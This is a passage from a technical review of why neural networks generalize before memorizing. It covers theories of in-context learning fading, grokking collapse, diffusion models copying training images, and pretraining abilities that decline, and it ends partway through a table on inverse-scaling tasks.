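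The constant γ scales the loss term, α accounts for the network learning less from each further example than an ideal learner would, and β sets how heavily training penalizes complexity. The researchers fitted all three to the outputs of real networks. Each fit covered 11 training runs, with pools of 4 to 4,096 tasks. It used 80 percent of the combinations of training time and pool size, and the researchers tested it on the other 20 percent.

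The formula predicted the networks' outputs closely on both parts. Across many versions of the regression task, it accounted for 97 percent of the variation in the outputs on average. The researchers also measured directly how close each network was to the two predictors. They did not use this measure to fit the formula, yet its correlation with *p* was 0.98 or 0.99 in each of the three kinds of task: regression, classification and drawing balls from urns. The formula therefore correctly predicted when the general method appeared and when it faded. All three constants were necessary. Without α, for instance, the formula predicted memorization much too early. The fitted β was smaller in networks with wider feed-forward layers, which memorize more.

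Setting *p* to one half gives the time at which memorization takes over:

*N*\* = [complexity gap / (γΔ*L*)]^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, doubling the ratio in brackets would make the switch four times as late. As the two predictors become more alike, Δ*L* approaches zero and the switch can come arbitrarily late. In the urn task, most of the observed switching times followed the formula, but the last two were later than predicted.

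The formula applies only after a short initial phase in which a network resembles neither predictor. In three versions of the classification task, the networks also memorized a few items more readily than expected from the compressed file sizes. The researchers corrected for this by multiplying the size of the generalizing predictor's code by five.

A close fit also doesn't prove that complexity causes the delay. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, kept the number of tasks at 256 and changed only the statistics of the task vectors. This delayed memorization in some transformers and prevented it for the whole run in others. Storing 256 vectors should take about as many bits either way, so their compressed size is unlikely to explain the difference.

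### Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference

The free-energy formula describes Bayesian learning, which keeps a probability distribution over all possible weights, whereas gradient descent follows a single path through them. In the formula, *n* is the number of examples, and Carroll and colleagues use it only as an analogy for training time. Their version therefore predicts the order of events, but not the step at which the network switches from one solution to another.

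There are reasons to expect ordinary training to resemble Bayesian learning somewhat. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the theory is exact only for Bayesian learning, but that gradient descent has been derived as an approximation to a Bayesian update rule. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) shows that when an idealized form of gradient descent with added noise moves among equally good solutions, it drifts towards those with more freedom to vary. Lau and colleagues found a similar tendency in an image classifier, where higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to a lower LLC, even though most runs reached a training loss near zero. These results support a preference for simplicity, but they don't show that accuracy overtakes it in the way the formula describes. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret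 Landscape* (2026) still calls the link to ordinary training conjectural.

The formula also implies that ridge must eventually give way, since any loss gap outweighs the complexity term once *n* is large enough. Yet networks above the threshold stayed near ridge, perhaps because they had limited storage, trained too little or lost flexibility. Too little training seems less likely, because the network with 256 tasks was closest to ridge, as measured by its loss on unseen tasks, at step 29,700 of 150,000. If the delay only grew gradually with the number of tasks, networks just above the threshold should have had time to turn away too. Some evidence supports a loss of flexibility, because the late decline in the LLC began around when networks near the threshold would have had to switch. An earlier study of similar networks found that many weights collapsed towards zero during such a decline.

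*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* reports the slow drift towards memorization in its regression runs as well as in the urn task. With 256 and 512 tasks, the networks moved closer to both predictors, but faster towards the memorizing one. This is weak evidence that they would eventually lose the general method, because a network can move closer to both while it is still becoming more accurate. With a constant learning rate, the movement towards memorization also often levelled off early. Lowering the learning rate over time sometimes prevented this. In one regression setting, lowering it worked after an initial rise lasting 500 steps but failed after one lasting 5,000.

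Grokking is a further problem because the network memorizes first, even though the generalizing solution is simpler and fits the training data about as well. When the losses are equal, the two terms of the formula favour the simpler solution at every *n*, so they can't explain the initial memorization. Carroll and colleagues note that smaller terms, which the formula omits, might explain it.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, separate which solution the theory ranks higher from when training reaches it. They trained small networks on modular addition with 100 random seeds. After the networks had memorized the training data, the LLC rose to a peak and then fell, while accuracy on held-out data rose sharply. This fits a move to a simpler solution, but the theory doesn't predict when that move happens, because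 the timing depends on how gradient descent gets from one solution to the other. Likewise, even if the theory ranks ridge and dMMSE correctly, it doesn't describe how training produces either one.

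## Is it a race between circuits, or one function learned in stages?

Most theories that directly describe the training process treat the general method and memorization as separate circuits that a network learns at different speeds. Turnbull and Simon argue instead that the network learns only the memorizing function, and that an unfinished version of it happens to generalize.

### Two independent circuits

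In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) studied a simplified version of the image-labelling task. The training data contains K items, each a random vector with a permanent label of +1 or −1. The network reads 100 labelled items and must then label a copy of one of them. A one-layer transformer memorized the labels when K was well below 10,000 and learned in context when K was well above that.

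Their theory treats the network's output as the sum of two scores. An attention head finds the copy in the context and passes on its label, while the feed-forward layers recall the stored label. Two numbers describe the head: β is how sharply it attends to the matching item, and *w* is how strongly the copied label affects the output. Before in-context learning forms, they change at the rates

d*w*/d*t* = (c₁/N)(e^β − c₂*w*)

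dβ/d*t* = (c₁/N) *w*e^β

where N is the number of items in the context. The factor c₁ is the average probability that the feed-forward layers, on their own, give to the wrong label of a training item, and c₂ is another number between 0 and 1 that depends on those layers. Because β and *w* each speed up the other's growth, in-context learning forms suddenly after a long delay. Both rates are proportional to c₁, so the head learns more slowly as the stored labels improve. If the feed-forward layers memorize everything first, in-context learning never forms.

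The theory predicts how the threshold for the number of labels, K, depends on the context length, N. In-context learning takes time proportional to N, and in separate experiments without attention, the time needed to memorize K labels grew as K^0.7. The two times should therefore be equal when K is proportional to N^1.43, so doubling the context length should multiply the threshold by about 2.7. The exponent measured in the transformer was 1.41. The theory also correctly predicted that runs near the threshold would either learn in context fairly early or never do so.

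These results explain whether in-context learning forms, but not why it fades. Once it has formed, the loss is approximately

loss ≈ *m*e^(−*w*) + λ*w*²/2

where *m* measures how much the feed-forward layers still have to memorize and λ is the strength of an L2 penalty on *w*. This loss is lowest when *w*e^*w* = *m*/λ. If λ is 0.001, the best value of *w* is 5.2 when *m* is 1, 1.7 when *m* is 0.01 and 0.09 when *m* is 0.0001. As memorization progresses, copying does less to reduce the loss, and the penalty shrinks it. The process is slow because strong copying also leaves little error for the feed-forward layers to learn from.

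Without the penalty, *w* keeps growing and in-context learning doesn't fade. In the transformer, in-context learning faded when the penalty was heavier on the attention head than on the feed-forward layers. This looks like the opposite of Singh and colleagues' result, in which in-context learning faded without a penalty and lasted with one. Part of the difference probably comes from the task. Nguyen and Reddy's context contains an exact copy of the query, so copying leaves almost no error for memorization to remove. In-context learning also lasted in the image experiments with exact copies. A penalty on the whole network also weakens both circuits, so its effect depends on which one it weakens more.

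The assumption that the circuits are independent has limits too. In the two-layer image network, both strategies used the same second-layer heads.

### Choosing the more accurate predictor

Bryan Chan, Xinyi Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, leave circuits aside and ask which strategy a network should prefer for each input. Their model combines two predictors:

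output = α × in-weights prediction + (1 − α) × in-context prediction

The in-weights predictor looks up the query in a stored table. The in-context predictor averages the labels in the context, giving more weight to those whose inputs resemble the query. The model learns a separate α, between 0 and 1, for each input.

With *n* training examples of a query and C possible labels, the extra loss of a good in-weights predictor is roughly

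(C − 1)/2 × (ln *n*)/*n*

With ten labels, the loss from memorization is about 0.21 after 100 examples and 0.004 after 10,000. The in-context predictor can't completely ignore irrelevant labels, so its loss has a lower limit. With eight labels in the context, one of them irrelevant, and the researchers' illustrative constants, that limit is about 0.03. In-context learning is therefore better until the query has appeared often enough for memorization to overtake it.

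The researchers show that training can find the better predictor by bounding its regret, which is the total loss during training minus the total loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. With standard gradient methods, regret grows more slowly than the number of examples, so the average regret per example approaches zero. The model therefore learns to rely on whichever predictor is more accurate for each input. In-context learning should last longest for rare classes because they take longest to memorize.

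Small transformers behaved this way on synthetic data with five common and five rare classes. They stopped using the context sooner for common classes, so for a time they relied on memorization for those classes while still using the context for rare ones. With 95 rare classes instead of five, in-context learning lasted longer but still faded.

In other conditions, in-context learning lasted throughout training or faded only partly. With strong noise in the inputs, memorization never became more accurate than in-context learning, which persisted at every dataset size up to about a million examples. Bryan Chan and colleagues also tested data without noise in which the context always contained the answer, so either strategy could be perfectly accurate. In-context learning persisted through millions of steps on synthetic data. On Omniglot, it weakened after a few million steps but never disappeared.

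One Omniglot result contradicts the theory. With very noisy images, the transformer lost in-context learning as the dataset grew, even though a network trained to rely on memory never became more accurate than one trained to use the context.

The researchers also tested Gemini Nano 1, a Google language model with 1.8 billion parameters. They trained it further on eight questions about where particular people live, then stated in the prompt that each person lived in an invented city. The original model always repeated the invented city. The retrained model gave the memorized city for two people and a garbled name for two others. Memorization can therefore override the context in a language model, but this result is closer to catastrophic forgetting because the training data changed.

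### Efficient circuits and collapse after grokking

In Varma and colleagues' explanation of grokking, weight decay favours the more efficient circuit, the one that needs smaller weights for the same output. A memorizing circuit needs larger weights as the training set grows, while a generalizing circuit doesn't, so there should be a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient. The researchers confirmed that efficiency depends on dataset size by comparing networks trained on random labels, which can only memorize, with networks trained on enough data for the generalizing circuit to dominate.

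In this theory, the circuit that is faster to learn appears first, and the more efficient one remains. Grokking happens when the generalizing circuit is slower to learn but more efficient. By the same reasoning, a general method should appear and then fade when it is faster to learn but less efficient, which requires a dataset below the critical size. With enough data, weight decay should preserve in-context learning, and Varma and colleagues suggest that this is why L2 regularization preserved it in the image experiments. The modular arithmetic network that He and colleagues trained lost its general method despite strong weight decay. That fits the theory only if 256 rules were too few to make memorization less efficient, but they didn't test this.

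The theory also predicts that the strength of weight decay shouldn't affect the final outcome, as long as there is some. In ungrokking, as predicted, final test accuracy depended on the size of the reduced dataset but hardly at all on the strength of weight decay. But in the image experiments, the decline was smaller when weight decay was stronger. The prediction applies to fully trained networks, though, and the networks in the image experiments may still have been changing.

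Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because grokking also happens without it. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports that some networks learned to generalize in modular arithmetic while their weights grew. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself also favors efficient circuits.

Generalization can also collapse after grokking even when the data doesn't change. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a small network without weight decay for 10 million steps on part of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Accuracy on new digits peaked at about 1 million steps and then fell to about 50 percent, while training accuracy stayed perfect. The efficiency theory doesn't cover this case because it assumes weight decay.

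In a later paper, *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026), Prakash and Martin report the same pattern in modular addition, where average test accuracy fell from 97 to 68 percent. It also occurred in a transformer that had learned to combine pairs of facts. Weight decay made the collapse on MNIST milder but didn't prevent it.

This collapse is a form of overfitting, since the test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. Prakash and Martin detect it from the weights alone by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix and looking for eigenvalues too large for a random matrix. These outliers appeared only during the collapse. Removing them usually made little difference or lowered test accuracy further, so they are a warning sign but haven't been shown to cause the collapse.

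### One function learned in stages

There is also evidence that networks learn simple statistics of their data before complex ones. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) found that image classifiers first use the means and covariances of their inputs and only later use higher-order statistics.

Learning in stages can itself make an ability fade. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, trained networks on ordinary images and tested them on artificial ones that matched only the low-order statistics of each class. The networks became good at classifying the artificial images early in training and then got worse. Pythia models showed a similar rise and fall on text generated from the frequencies of single tokens or token pairs, but later improved again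 by learning the frequencies from the context.

Turnbull and Simon apply this idea to the regression task. They use kernel regression, which makes predictions of the form

prediction for *z* = a₁K(*z*, *z*₁) + a₂K(*z*, *z*₂) + … + a_nK(*z*, *z*_n)

where *z* is a whole sequence of examples plus the new input, and *z*₁ to *z*_n are the training sequences. K is a fixed measure of similarity, and training adjusts only the numbers a₁ to a_n. There are no adjustable features and no circuits to form. Yet kernel regression also generalizes to new tasks first and memorizes later.

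It does so because it learns the components of the target function in order of polynomial degree. In the earlier example with two training tasks, the slopes 1 and −1, the dMMSE prediction can be written as

tanh(*s*/σ²) × *x*

where *x* is the new input and *s* is the sum of each earlier input times its output. With one example at *x* = 1 and *y* = 0.5, and a noise variance of 0.25, the estimated slope is tanh(2) = 0.964, as before. When *s*/σ² is small, the prediction expands to

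(*s*/σ²)*x* − (*s*/σ²)³*x*/3 + …

The leading term multiplies three quantities from the sequence (an earlier input, its output and the new input), so it has degree three. On average, *s* is proportional to the true slope, whether or not that slope was in the pool, so this term can also make estimates for new tasks. The next term has degree seven and helps to pull the estimate towards 1 or −1. Kernel regression learns a rescaled version of the degree-three term first, so for a while it behaves like a general method.

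The same reasoning applies in more dimensions. The degree-one component uses the average of the training tasks, and the degree-three component estimates the current task from the examples. Higher-degree components depend mainly on higher-order statistics of the task pool, such as its skewness. A normal distribution has no such structure, and ridge is the best predictor for normally distributed tasks. Ridge is therefore approximately dMMSE cut off after degree three.

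Turnbull and Simon describe three phases for a pool of 16 tasks with five dimensions and seven examples per sequence.

| Phase | What kernel regression learns | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The average training task | High | High |
| 2 | The degree-three component | Falls | Falls to its lowest point, near that of ridge |
| 3 | Higher-degree components | Falls to that of dMMSE | Rises to that of dMMSE |

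Learning the degree-three component takes roughly L²d²/2 training sequences, where L is the number of examples and d is the number of dimensions. Here that is about 600. The kernel regression experiments stopped at 50,000 sequences, so the curves for the third phase are largely theoretical. But networks with fixed random features, which can train on far more data, went through all three phases in a similar task. Their error on new tasks fell as they learned the degree-three component, between about 100,000 and 1 million sequences, and rose again after about 10 million.

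The approximation to ridge is best when the context is long. With L examples in d dimensions, the degree-three component recovers a fraction L/(L + d + 1) of the general solution, which is only 54 percent for seven examples in five dimensions.

On this account, task diversity helps because a larger pool's statistics are closer to those of a normal distribution, but a small, carefully chosen pool can have the same effect. With only four tasks in three dimensions, chosen to average zero and vary equally in every direction, a network with fixed features generalized almost perfectly. It still hadn't memorized the tasks after a billion sequences.

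The experiment with 256 tasks tested whether this also applies to transformers. All the pools had a mean of zero and equal variance in every direction, but they differed in their fourth cumulant, which measures how heavy the tails are compared with a normal distribution. Transformers trained on an ordinary random pool approached ridge and then memorized. Memorization began later when Turnbull and Simon reduced the fourth cumulant to 30 percent of its usual value, and it didn't begin within the run when they removed it. The two altered pools were also symmetric, so neither had skewness, and comparing them therefore gives the cleanest evidence that the fourth cumulant matters.

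### Comparing the theories

*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) connects learning speed with simplicity by counting parameters. It studies documents that each draw their words from one of D topics, the same kind of task as drawing balls from urns. The general method predicts the next word by counting the words so far. The specialized method recognizes the topic, which requires learning roughly DK numbers, where K is the size of the vocabulary. The counting rule belongs to a family with only K² parameters, however many topics there are.

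Specialization should begin at around DK/T training documents, where D is the number of topics, K is the number of possible words and T is the number of words per document. With 512 topics, 32 possible words and 128 words per document, that is 128 documents, and doubling the number of topics doubles it. The amount of data needed for the general method doesn't depend on D. One-layer transformers matched both predictions without any fitted constants. In this theory, the simpler method also needs less data, so a race and a preference for simplicity would produce the same order of events. But the results mostly compare networks trained on different amounts of data, so they don't show how a single network changes during training.

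| Theory | Effect of more tasks or classes | Effect of a weight penalty | Final state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent circuits (Nguyen and Reddy) | Memorization takes longer | Causes fading if it falls mainly on attention | Both circuits remain if there is no penalty |
| Choice by accuracy (Bryan Chan and colleagues) | Each class takes longer to memorize | No prediction | The more accurate predictor for each input |
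| Circuit efficiency (Varma and colleagues) | Memorization becomes less efficient with more distinct examples | Favours the more efficient circuit | The more efficient circuit, or a mixture if they are close |
| Accuracy against simplicity (Carroll and colleagues) | Memorization gains less and costs more | No separate prediction | The more accurate solution, given enough data |
| Parameter counting (Cagnetta and Christensen) | Specialization needs more data | Can preserve the general method | The specialized method, if nothing constrains the network |
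| Polynomial components (Turnbull and Simon) | Higher-degree components shrink | No specific prediction | The full memorizing function |

All six theories predict that memorization takes longer, is harder or helps less when there is more to memorize, such as more tasks or classes, so the many experiments that confirm this don't favour any one theory. Turnbull and Simon's transformer experiment is more informative because it kept the number of tasks fixed. A circuit theory could explain the result if pools with a small fourth cumulant are harder to memorize, but only the polynomial theory predicted it. A change in how much memorizing helps probably doesn't explain the result, because the ideal memorizing predictors for the different pools performed similarly.

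The best evidence for a race comes from the Markov chain experiments, where changing the speed of either circuit moved the lower threshold. Gibson and colleagues add that the two thresholds explain why the same competition can look like a race in some experiments and like limited storage in others. But a race explains only which method forms first. The general method fades later only if memorization also offers a lower loss or a smaller penalty.

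The theories' predictions about the final state differ less than the table suggests. In the regression task, dMMSE is more accurate than ridge on the training tasks, so a theory based on accuracy also predicts that the network will end up memorizing. In labelling tasks, copying and memorizing can be equally accurate, and in that case in-context learning can last. The predictions differ most clearly on regularization. Varma and colleagues' theory depends on the total size of the weights, whereas Nguyen and Reddy's depends on which weights are penalized. The image experiments support Nguyen and Reddy's theory, because a penalty on the feed-forward layers slowed the decline of in-context learning, while one on the attention layers alone didn't help.

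The circuit and polynomial explanations can both be right, because the first describes how a network computes its predictions and the second describes which function those predictions follow. Kernel regression shows that a general method can appear and fade without any competition between circuits, but it doesn't show that transformers work the same way. In kernel regression, the degree-three component remains and higher-degree components are added to it. In the two-layer image network, the heads that supported in-context learning took on a different role. Turnbull and Simon's transformer experiment measured only prediction errors, which can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

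## Why do diffusion models produce new images before they copy their training data?

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. If a model trains for long enough on a small enough set of images, it stops producing new images and starts producing near-copies of its training images, while its training loss keeps falling. Researchers can estimate fairly well when the ability to produce new images starts to fade.

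### Learning to remove noise

A training step takes an image and mixes it with random noise:

noisy image = √*a* × image + √(1 − *a*) × noise

The number *a* lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller *a* means more noise. The network receives the noisy image and the noise level, and is trained to predict the noise with a mean squared error loss. Predicting the noise amounts to estimating the original image. To generate an image, the network starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the noise it predicts.

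As in the regression task, the best estimate is a probability-weighted average, here of all the images that the noise could be hiding. But the training loss covers only the *n* training images, so its exact minimum is

estimate = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_n x_n, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖noisy image − √*a* xᵢ‖² / 2(1 − *a*))

This has the same form as dMMSE, with training images in place of training tasks. Suppose two one-pixel training images have values 1 and −1, and the noisy value is 0.3. When *a* is 0.5, the weights are 0.70 and 0.30, so the estimate is 0.40. When *a* is 0.9, the first image has almost all the weight, and the estimate is 0.99. As the noise decreases, the estimate approaches a single training image.

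A diffusion model that reached the minimum of its training loss could only reproduce its training data, so it generates new images only because training stops short of that minimum. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, contrast this with classifiers, which can fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new data.

### Measuring copying and quality

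The usual test for copying compares a generated image with the two training images closest to it. The generated image counts as a copy if

distance to the nearest / distance to the second nearest < 1/3

An image at distance 2 from one training image and at least 10 from all the others has a ratio of at most 0.2, so it counts as a copy. An image at distances 8 and 10 from its two nearest training images has a ratio of 0.8, so it does not. The test misses copies of an image that appears twice in the training set, because the two distances are then equal. Some studies instead use a network designed to detect copied images, and count a generated image as a copy if its similarity to any training image exceeds a threshold.

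Most studies measure image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images after an image classifier has processed them. A lower FID indicates better quality.

### An early time and a late time

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on 128 to 32,768 celebrity faces from the CelebA dataset, reduced to 32 by 32 greyscale pixels. At 40 points in each run, they generated 10,000 images and measured the FID and the share that were copies of training images.

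In networks with 4 million parameters, FID was lowest after about 100,000 steps, regardless of the number of training images (*n*). The share of generated images that were copies stayed at zero until about 300*n* steps and then rose. With 1,024 training images, for example, the network produced no copies at step 190,000, but by step 1.62 million, 47 percent of its images were copies.

Between the two times, the network produces images that are both good and new. For *n* = 1,000, the approximate figures are:

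| Training images | Good images from step | Copies from step | Length of the safe window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *n* = 1,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 200,000 |
| 2*n* = 2,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 | 500,000 |
| 10*n* = 10,000 | 100,000 | 3,000,000 | 2,900,000 |

Training on ten times as many images makes the window more than 14 times as long. With fewer than about 330 training images, there is no window, because the model starts copying before the images it generates become good.

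Bonnaire and colleagues found that copying begins later with a larger dataset even when the network trains on each image equally often. They used every training image at every step, with datasets of 128 to 512 images, and the number of steps before copying began still grew in proportion to the number of images, *n*. The delay therefore can't be explained by the fact that a network usually trains on each image less often when the dataset is larger.

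Doubling the network's width roughly halved both the training time before it produced new images and the time before it began copying its training data. The smallest dataset that left a gap between the two therefore stayed about the same. However, the experiments covered only three network sizes, from 1 to 16 million parameters.

### Why the late time depends on the number of images

At low noise, the exact minimum combines a smooth function, which any large sample of images would give, with a sharp pull towards each training image. Bonnaire and colleagues calculated how quickly gradient descent learns each part in a simplified network with *d* inputs and *p* features. The features are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the weights that combine them into an output. George, Veiga and Macris, in *Denoising Score Matching with Random Features*, had already calculated such a network's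 losses at the end of training.

The loss is a quadratic function of the adjustable weights, so the error splits into independent parts that shrink at different speeds. Each part belongs to an eigenvalue λ of a matrix that records how the features vary together on the noisy training data. After training time τ, the part has shrunk by the factor

e^(−cλτ*d*/*p*)

where c depends on the noise level. Learning it therefore takes time proportional to (*p*/*d*)/λ. When there are many more features than training images and many more images than inputs, the eigenvalues form three groups:

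| Number of eigenvalues | Typical size | Learning time | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *d* | *p*/*d* | Constant | Training and test loss both fall |
| *n* | *p*/*n* | Proportional to *n*/*d* | Training loss falls, test loss rises |
| The remaining *p* − *n* − *d* | Constant | Irrelevant | None on either loss |

The *d* large eigenvalues set the early time, and the *n* smaller ones set the late time. Doubling the dataset halves the smaller eigenvalues and so doubles the time before the network overfits. The number of features cancels out of both times, so this theory doesn't explain why wider networks were faster in the experiments on faces.

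Once *n* exceeds *p*, the network has too few adjustable weights to produce a separate pull towards every training image. It then can't memorize the images however long it trains, though some gap between training and test loss remains. Bonnaire and colleagues expect a similar threshold in the networks they trained on faces, but they didn't locate it.

*Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart, 2025) derives the same dependence on *n* for kernel regression with a broad class of similarity measures. The pull towards one image acts only close to that image, in a region that contains 1/*n* of the training data. The corresponding eigenvalues are therefore proportional to 1/*n*, and learning the pull takes time at least proportional to *n*. As in Turnbull and Simon's account of regression, the general solution is an incomplete version of the memorizing one.

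### Stopping early in much larger networks

Favero and colleagues also tested whether the safe window exists when a network has far more parameters than it needs to memorize its training data. They trained networks with about 500 million parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. All the networks eventually produced copies, which by the end made up from 1 percent of generated images with the largest dataset to 100 percent with the smaller ones. The network trained on 16,384 images reached its best FID, 5.4, just before it began copying.

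Because the onset of copying is proportional to *n*, developers could measure it on small datasets and calculate when to stop training on a large one. Favero and colleagues fitted the relationship to datasets of up to 2,048 images, and their prediction for 16,384 images was within 12 percent of the measured onset. The onset was also proportional to *n* in a 165-million-parameter text diffusion model, which learns to fill in masked characters.

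In another experiment, two models trained on separate sets of 2,048 faces generated images from the same random noise. The images were almost identical until copying began, so up to that point the models had learned much the same thing from different faces. After that, each model's images became more like its own training set.

But stopping early can't make up for too little data. The researchers also trained networks on strings from an artificial grammar with several levels of rules. Learning the full grammar took about 4,000 strings. With 16,384 strings, the network produced valid new strings before it began to copy. With 1,024 or fewer, most of the strings it produced broke some rule until it began to copy valid ones.

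### What the network learns before it copies

Marion and Wu argue that the delay before copying largely explains why big diffusion models don't copy, and that research should turn to what the models learn during that time. They distinguish novelty from fidelity, which is how closely the generated images match real ones overall. Pure noise, for instance, has novelty but no fidelity.

In experiments on CIFAR-10, more training images delayed copying and improved the best fidelity a network reached before copying began. Larger networks copied sooner but also reached better fidelity, so the ratio of parameters to images can't account for both effects. Smaller batches and higher learning rates also improved fidelity.

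In some runs, FID fell, rose and fell again instead of improving steadily, for reasons that Marion and Wu couldn't identify. FID was also nearly the same whether they compared the generated images with training images or with test images, even after copying had begun. FID measured in this way therefore can't distinguish new images from copies.

A model can also start to depend on particular training images before it copies any of them. In *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) compared models trained on separate sets of 1,024 CelebA faces. The models' images were most alike well before the test loss reached its minimum, then grew less alike and closer to each model's own training faces. Even so, fewer than 0.1 percent counted as copies under the usual test. This conflicts with Favero and colleagues' finding that such models diverge only when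 copying begins.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues attribute the early bias to networks learning coarse features before fine details. Almost any sample of faces is enough to learn the coarse features. Fine details need more data, so the network fills them in from its training images, and it can still become more accurate on new faces as it does so. In an artificial task with a known right answer, the bias was large with 5,000 training sequences and negligible with 70,000. Where privacy matters, stopping training at the lowest test loss may therefore be too late, at least with small datasets.

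Some training images are also at greater risk of being copied than others. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) found that diffusion models copy typical examples first, whereas classifiers often memorize unusual ones individually. When they trained networks on 20,000 different strings from a grammar in which some rules were much more common than others, strings built from common parts appeared as copies first, although no string occurred twice. The same happened with 10,000 CelebA faces, whose rarity they estimated from labels such as "bald" or "wearing lipstick". Removing duplicates from a dataset therefore doesn't protect every image. Greater variety helps, because networks took longer to copy datasets with more rare features.

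Before either network copied much, it overproduced common features, which the researchers call "slop". In the grammar experiments, the training and test losses generally separated before this happened, so stopping training when they separated would have avoided it. A slightly later checkpoint could already overproduce common features, even if it produced almost no exact copies.

### Signals for when to stop

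Measuring the share of copies directly means generating thousands of images at every checkpoint. Checking whether validation loss rises takes less computation, but it doesn't always reveal copying. Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, trained networks on 128 to 4,096 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Validation loss fell throughout training, even though every network except the one trained on 4,096 photographs ended up producing only copies. It is unclear why validation loss behaved so differently in the CelebA and CIFAR-10 experiments.

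Sule and colleagues propose using the curvature of the loss instead, which can be computed without generating images. For a given image, curvature is the sum of the squared second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels, so it is high when the slope of the loss changes sharply as the image changes. On CelebA, average curvature was similar for training and validation images until copying began to accelerate, and then the two averages diverged.

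The method isn't yet a reliable stopping rule. The researchers suggest stopping when the relative gap between the two curvatures peaks, but they acknowledge that most networks trained on ImageNet were already copying by then. Stopping once the gap passes a threshold could end training earlier, but they don't establish what the threshold should be. Curvature also failed to predict how often a network would copy a particular image.

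Another problem with calculating the stopping time from smaller datasets is that the effect of batch size is disputed. In Favero and colleagues' tests on simple networks, copying began after about the same number of steps whether batches were small or contained the whole dataset. In Marion and Wu's experiments, doubling the batch size halved the number of steps. The two groups used different networks and optimization methods, which may explain the conflict. A stopping time measured at one batch size may therefore not apply at another.

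### Do large deployed models reach the copying phase?

Large models probably don't reach the phase in which most of their output is copied. Marion and Wu conjecture that, for most practical datasets, reaching it would exceed any reasonable training budget. If the figure of 300 steps per image held for a billion images, copying would begin after 300 billion steps. This estimate extrapolates from experiments with at most 32,768 images, and larger networks and faster optimization methods would reduce it, perhaps greatly.

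However, deployed models do copy some individual images. Garnier-Brun and colleagues point out that Imagen, a Google model whose developers reported no overfitting, sometimes reproduces training images almost exactly. *Broken Memories* (2026) tests ways to detect and prevent copying in Stable Diffusion, a family of open models that generate images from text. It uses 500 prompts known to trigger copying in early versions and 219 prompts for a later version.

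Diffusion models probably start copying an image sooner if it is repeated in the training data. In Favero and colleagues' kernel argument, a model learns the pull towards an image at a speed proportional to that image's share of the data. They assume that all the images are different, but the same reasoning suggests that duplicates increase this speed. *Broken Memories* fine-tuned, or further trained, one model on 200 images repeated 200 times each, along with 120,000 others. Each repeated image made up 1/800 of the data, so the model should begin to copy it about as early as if the dataset contained only 800 images.

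Fine-tuning on a small collection carries a similar risk even without duplicates. Favero and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 8,192 captioned images. After 8,192 steps, its output was about as varied as the collection itself. By step 262,144, the average similarity between a generated image and the nearest training image had doubled. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that uses fewer computing resources by training only small added matrices. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that copying with LoRA increased with the rank of those matrices, which determines how many parameters are added.

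Text prompts can also make copying more likely. If a caption belongs to only one training image, a model that exactly minimized the loss for that caption would reproduce that image, however large the rest of the dataset is. A real model shares much of what it learns between captions, so it may never reach that minimum. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) attributes copying in Stable Diffusion to the vectors that represent the prompt.

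It is hard to tell how common such cases are in other deployed models. According to *Finding DoRI* (2025), Stable Diffusion 1.4 is the only model with a comprehensive public list of prompts that trigger copying.

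## Which abilities peak and then decline as language models are pretrained?

Most abilities that standard benchmarks measure keep improving throughout pretraining. The clearest declines are in performance on tasks where a habit that helps a model predict ordinary text leads it to wrong answers, in how well a model's predictions match human reading, and in how well a model withstands later fine-tuning. Some very small models also get worse overall late in training, probably for unrelated reasons.

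### Early evidence from contest tasks

The first evidence came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, report that 11 of the 99 entries won prizes. Crowdworkers agreed with the intended answers on at least 98 percent of the examples they checked, so the tasks were not ambiguous.

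Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, asked whether a single model also gets worse at such tasks during training. They tested eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints between 4 billion and 300 billion tokens. Their 12 tests were ten of the winning tasks and two versions of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The largest model got worse on eight of the 12 as it trained.

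| Task | Correct behaviour | Habit that gives the wrong answer | Change during training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA (two versions) | Prefer the true answer | Repeating a common misconception | Decline, steeper in larger models |
| Memo Trap | End a famous quotation with a different word | Completing the quotation as usual | Decline, steeper in larger models |
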